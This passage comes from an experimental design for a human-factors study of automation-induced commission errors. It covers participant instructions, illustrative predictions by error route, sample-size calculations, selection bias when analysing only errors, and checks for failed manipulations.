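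Everyone reads the same on-screen instructions, which say that the aid is right about nine times in ten, that the dials are always accurate, and how operators gain and lose points. The instructions don't tell anyone to check, because people who check out of obedience might do so however high the cost of checking is. They also say that the session may last up to 40 minutes, so that nobody expects it to end with the critical fault.

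The wording matters, and researchers have tested it as a treatment. Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, varied how strongly instructions stressed engagement and accountability in a process-control task. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. People who read about possible system errors verified more than people who read only general information. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase verification.

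Stating the aid's error rate will therefore probably increase checking in every group. It also makes the first failure less surprising, so the experiment may underestimate how often people err with an aid they believe to be perfect. But if people had to guess the error rate, the experimenter would not know what a rational person should do. Hearing that an aid can fail seems to change behaviour less than seeing it fail, so some people should still err on the critical diagnosis.

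The simulation stops as soon as the operator accepts or rejects the critical diagnosis, before they choose a repair. The operator then reports the nitrogen flow, with "don't know" as an option, followed by the colour of a small label on the dial, and finally the aid's diagnosis. The experimenter also needs to measure, before the critical fault, how reliable operators think the aid is. Manzey and colleagues hid their question about trust in the aid among 18 questions about all the parts of the system, which is a good way to avoid arousing suspicion.

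The experimenter should choose the exclusion criteria in advance and keep them few. One reasonable rule is to exclude people whose cursor was off the target for more than half the time between alarms. People who never open the panel or whose eye-tracking data are missing stay in, since their decisions still count towards the error rate. People who misreport what the aid diagnosed also stay in the main analysis, but the experimenter should repeat it without them.

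### What each route predicts

A longer wait should mainly reduce how many people open the panel. A less noticeable flow dial should mainly reduce how many of those who open it take in the flow reading. The table shows what would happen under a set of invented figures. It assumes that 90% of people open the panel when there is no wait and 65% when there is one. Of those who open it, 90% take in the reading when the dial's salience is high and 65% when it is low. Of those who take in the reading, 5% follow the aid anyway, while 90% of everyone else follow it.

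| Group | Error without opening the panel | Error after opening it and missing the flow | Error after taking in the flow | All commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salience, free | 9.0% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 21.2% |
| Low salience, free | 9.0% | 28.4% | 2.9% | 40.3% |
| High salience, costly | 31.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 40.3% |
| Low salience, costly | 31.5% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 54.1% |

The "low salience, free" and "high salience, costly" groups have the same error rate, 40.3%, but their errors mostly have different causes. In the first group, 70% of the errors come from people who opened the panel and missed the flow, while in the second, 78% come from people who never opened it. A pulsing frame would therefore help the first group but do almost nothing for the second. An experimenter who counted only errors would treat the two displays as equally bad.

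The table also shows why the experimenter should not compare raw numbers of errors by route. With low salience, errors after missing the flow fall from 28.4% to 20.5% when the panel becomes costly, but only because fewer people open it. The fair comparison is the share of people who open the panel and miss the flow, which is 35% in both groups.

Some people will open the panel but never look at the nitrogen dial. This technically counts as incomplete checking, but a change in salience is more likely to cause it than a change in cost. The experimenter should use the eye tracker to count them separately from people who looked at the dial but still could not report the flow.

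One variable may also affect the behavior that another is meant to change. Operators who find the panel hard to read may stop opening it, and operators who have waited eight seconds for it may read it more carefully.

The best estimate of discounting comes from the "high salience, free" group. If someone in that group looks at the flow, reports it correctly and still accepts the aid's diagnosis, neither cost nor salience is a plausible explanation. By the figures above, about 57 of the 70 people would look at the flow and report it correctly. If three of them still accepted the diagnosis, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 15%.

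A more demanding test would add a group that has to type the nitrogen flow into a log at every fault before accepting a diagnosis. Everyone in this group would have read the number, so the experimenter would not have to rely on participants' memory. But people can copy a number without thinking about what it means, so this group's errors would set an upper limit on discounting.

### Results that would count against the 2010 proposal

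Suppose separate tests show that the frame makes the dial easier to notice, and suppose everyone understands what the wait costs. If people then open the panel and take in the flow equally often in all four main groups, neither salience nor cost affects attention in this task. That conclusion requires precise estimates. With 140 people at each level of cost, the confidence interval for the difference in opening rates would extend about ten percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the experiment could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

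The results would also count against the proposal if most errors in every group came from people who had read the flow correctly, because failures of attention would then explain few of the errors, however hard the contradiction was to reach or notice. And if the "no information" group made no more errors than the "low salience, free" group, having the contradictory reading available would not have reduced errors.

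Less obviously, the frame could reduce errors without helping more people to take in the flow. People who had read the flow would trust it more when it was framed. Attention's share of the errors would then rise because discounting had fallen. The proposal would be correct as worded but wrong in its reasoning, since the frame would have changed people's judgement and not their attention.

If people checked less when the panel became costly, that would support the proposal, but it would not show that they had miscalculated without noticing. They might have deliberately decided that 8 cents was too much to pay.

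### How many people the experiment needs

To compare two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, a standard formula gives the number of people per group as

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 43% of the people with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. To detect a fall from 43% to 20%, the expression in brackets is about 1.82 and its square is 3.32. Dividing by 0.23² gives 62.8, or 63 people per group. The more conservative Fisher's exact test requires about 72 per group.

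Every person in the four main groups contributes to both comparisons. The test of salience combines the free and costly groups, so 32 people per group would give 64 at each level of salience. But the invented figures in the prediction table imply a smaller effect, with average error rates of 47% for low salience and 31% for high salience. Detecting that difference takes 137 people at each level, or 69 per group, so the protocol has 70.

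If errors are rarer, the experiment has to be much larger. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10% takes 199 people at each level. A pilot study of about 40 people in the "low salience, costly" group would show whether the task produces enough errors to study.

Testing the share of errors due to attention takes even more people, because only people who make errors contribute data. By the formula, detecting a rise in that share from 40% to 70% requires 42 errors per group. That means about 98 people per group at an error rate of 43%, and 210 at a rate of 20%. With 140 people at each level of salience, the prediction table implies about 43 errors at high salience and 66 at low, which is just enough.

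A shift that large is possible only if people often discount what they read. The 40% is close to the lower limit of 39% from the first AutoCAMS experiment. In the prediction table, discounting is rare, so attention's share is already 89% at high salience and rises only to 95% at low salience. Detecting that rise would take about 330 errors at each salience level, and getting that many at high salience would take more than 1,000 people.

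If 30% of people who take in the flow followed the aid anyway, instead of 5%, attention's share of the errors would run from 41% in the "high salience, free" group to 80% in the "low salience, costly" group, and 70 people in each of these groups would be enough to detect the difference. The experiment can test the claim about shares only if discounting is common. If it is rare, failures of attention cause nearly all the errors in every group, and finding no change in their share would not be evidence against the proposal.

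Testing the links directly takes far fewer people. If 10% of people leave the panel unopened when there is no wait and 35% do when there is one, 43 people at each level of cost are enough to detect the difference. Among people who open the panel, 43 at each level of salience are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 35% in the share who miss the flow. Interactions, however, would take too many people to test. In the prediction table, the wait adds 19 percentage points to the error rate at high salience and 14 at low salience, and detecting that five-point difference would take about 2,500 people per group.

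### The problem with analysing only people who erred

Random assignment makes the groups similar before the critical diagnosis, but the operators who follow that diagnosis are not a random sample of their group. Suppose 20% of operators always believe the aid, even after reading the flow correctly. The other 80% follow the aid only if they miss the flow, and 40% of them miss it at low salience, compared with 10% at high salience.

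| | Believers' errors | Other operators' errors | Total | Share due to discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salience | 20% | 32% | 52% | 38% |
| High salience | 20% | 8% | 28% | 71% |

The share of errors due to discounting nearly doubles, although nobody discounts more than before. With the frame, many operators who would have missed the flow notice it, so most of the remaining errors come from those who discount it. The 71% describes the remaining errors, but it is not evidence that the frame made people more stubborn.

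Comparing only people who took in the flow has a similar weakness. Those who took it in at low salience may be unusually careful, and careful people may discount it less.

The experimenter can avoid this by classifying everyone, including those who caught the error, and reporting each outcome as a percentage of the whole group. In the example, believers' errors are 20% of operators at both levels of salience, so the experimenter would correctly conclude that the frame did not change discounting. The experimenter can then report the share of errors due to attention as a secondary result that describes the errors.

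### The analysis plan and signs of a failed manipulation

The experimenter should register the plan before testing anyone. The two main comparisons are whether cost changes how many people open the panel, and whether salience changes how many of those who open it take in the flow. Because there are two comparisons, each should use a 2.5% significance level, which raises the number of people needed at each level of cost or salience from 43 to 52. The protocol has 140 people at each level of cost, and the prediction table implies that about 108 people will open the panel at each level of salience. The people who open the panel are not a random sample, so before comparing them by salience, the experimenter should check that the frame did not change how many people opened it.

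The experimenter next compares commission errors between the two levels of salience and between the two levels of cost. The experimenter then reports the percentage of each group that erred without opening the panel, after missing the flow, and after registering it. Each estimate should have a confidence interval, since some of these categories will contain only two or three people.

People who looked at the dial and followed the aid, but report a standard flow, may have missed the low flow or misremembered it. The experimenter should analyse the data twice, counting these people first as having missed the low flow and then as having discounted it. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions, the experiment has not settled how much discounting there was.

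The table lists signs that a manipulation has failed.

| Sign | Probable fault |
|---|---|
| More than about 15% of the group without an aid misdiagnose the critical fault | The information is incomplete or the training too short |
| People without an aid notice a change in the flow no sooner when it has the frame | The frame did not change salience |
| People told where to look read the flow faster when it has the frame | The frame changed legibility as well |
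| The "no information" group rejects the wrong diagnosis more often than correct ones | Something other than the flow reveals the error |
| Nearly everyone opens the costly panel | The price is too low |
| Just before the critical fault, the groups differ in how reliable they think the aid is | Expectations differ as well as displays |
| Fewer than about 10% err in any main group | The task is too easy to show differences |

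The noticing and reading tests need separate sessions, with people who are not in the main experiment. If the 40 people in the group without an aid were asked to watch for changes in the flow, they would learn which dial matters.

A failed check limits what the experiment can show but seldom makes all the data useless. If the frame did not make the flow easier to notice, the experimenter can still compare the free and costly panels by combining the data from both levels of salience. If the group without an aid often misdiagnoses the fault, the problem is more serious, because the experimenter cannot tell whether an operator who followed the aid neglected the evidence or could not interpret it.
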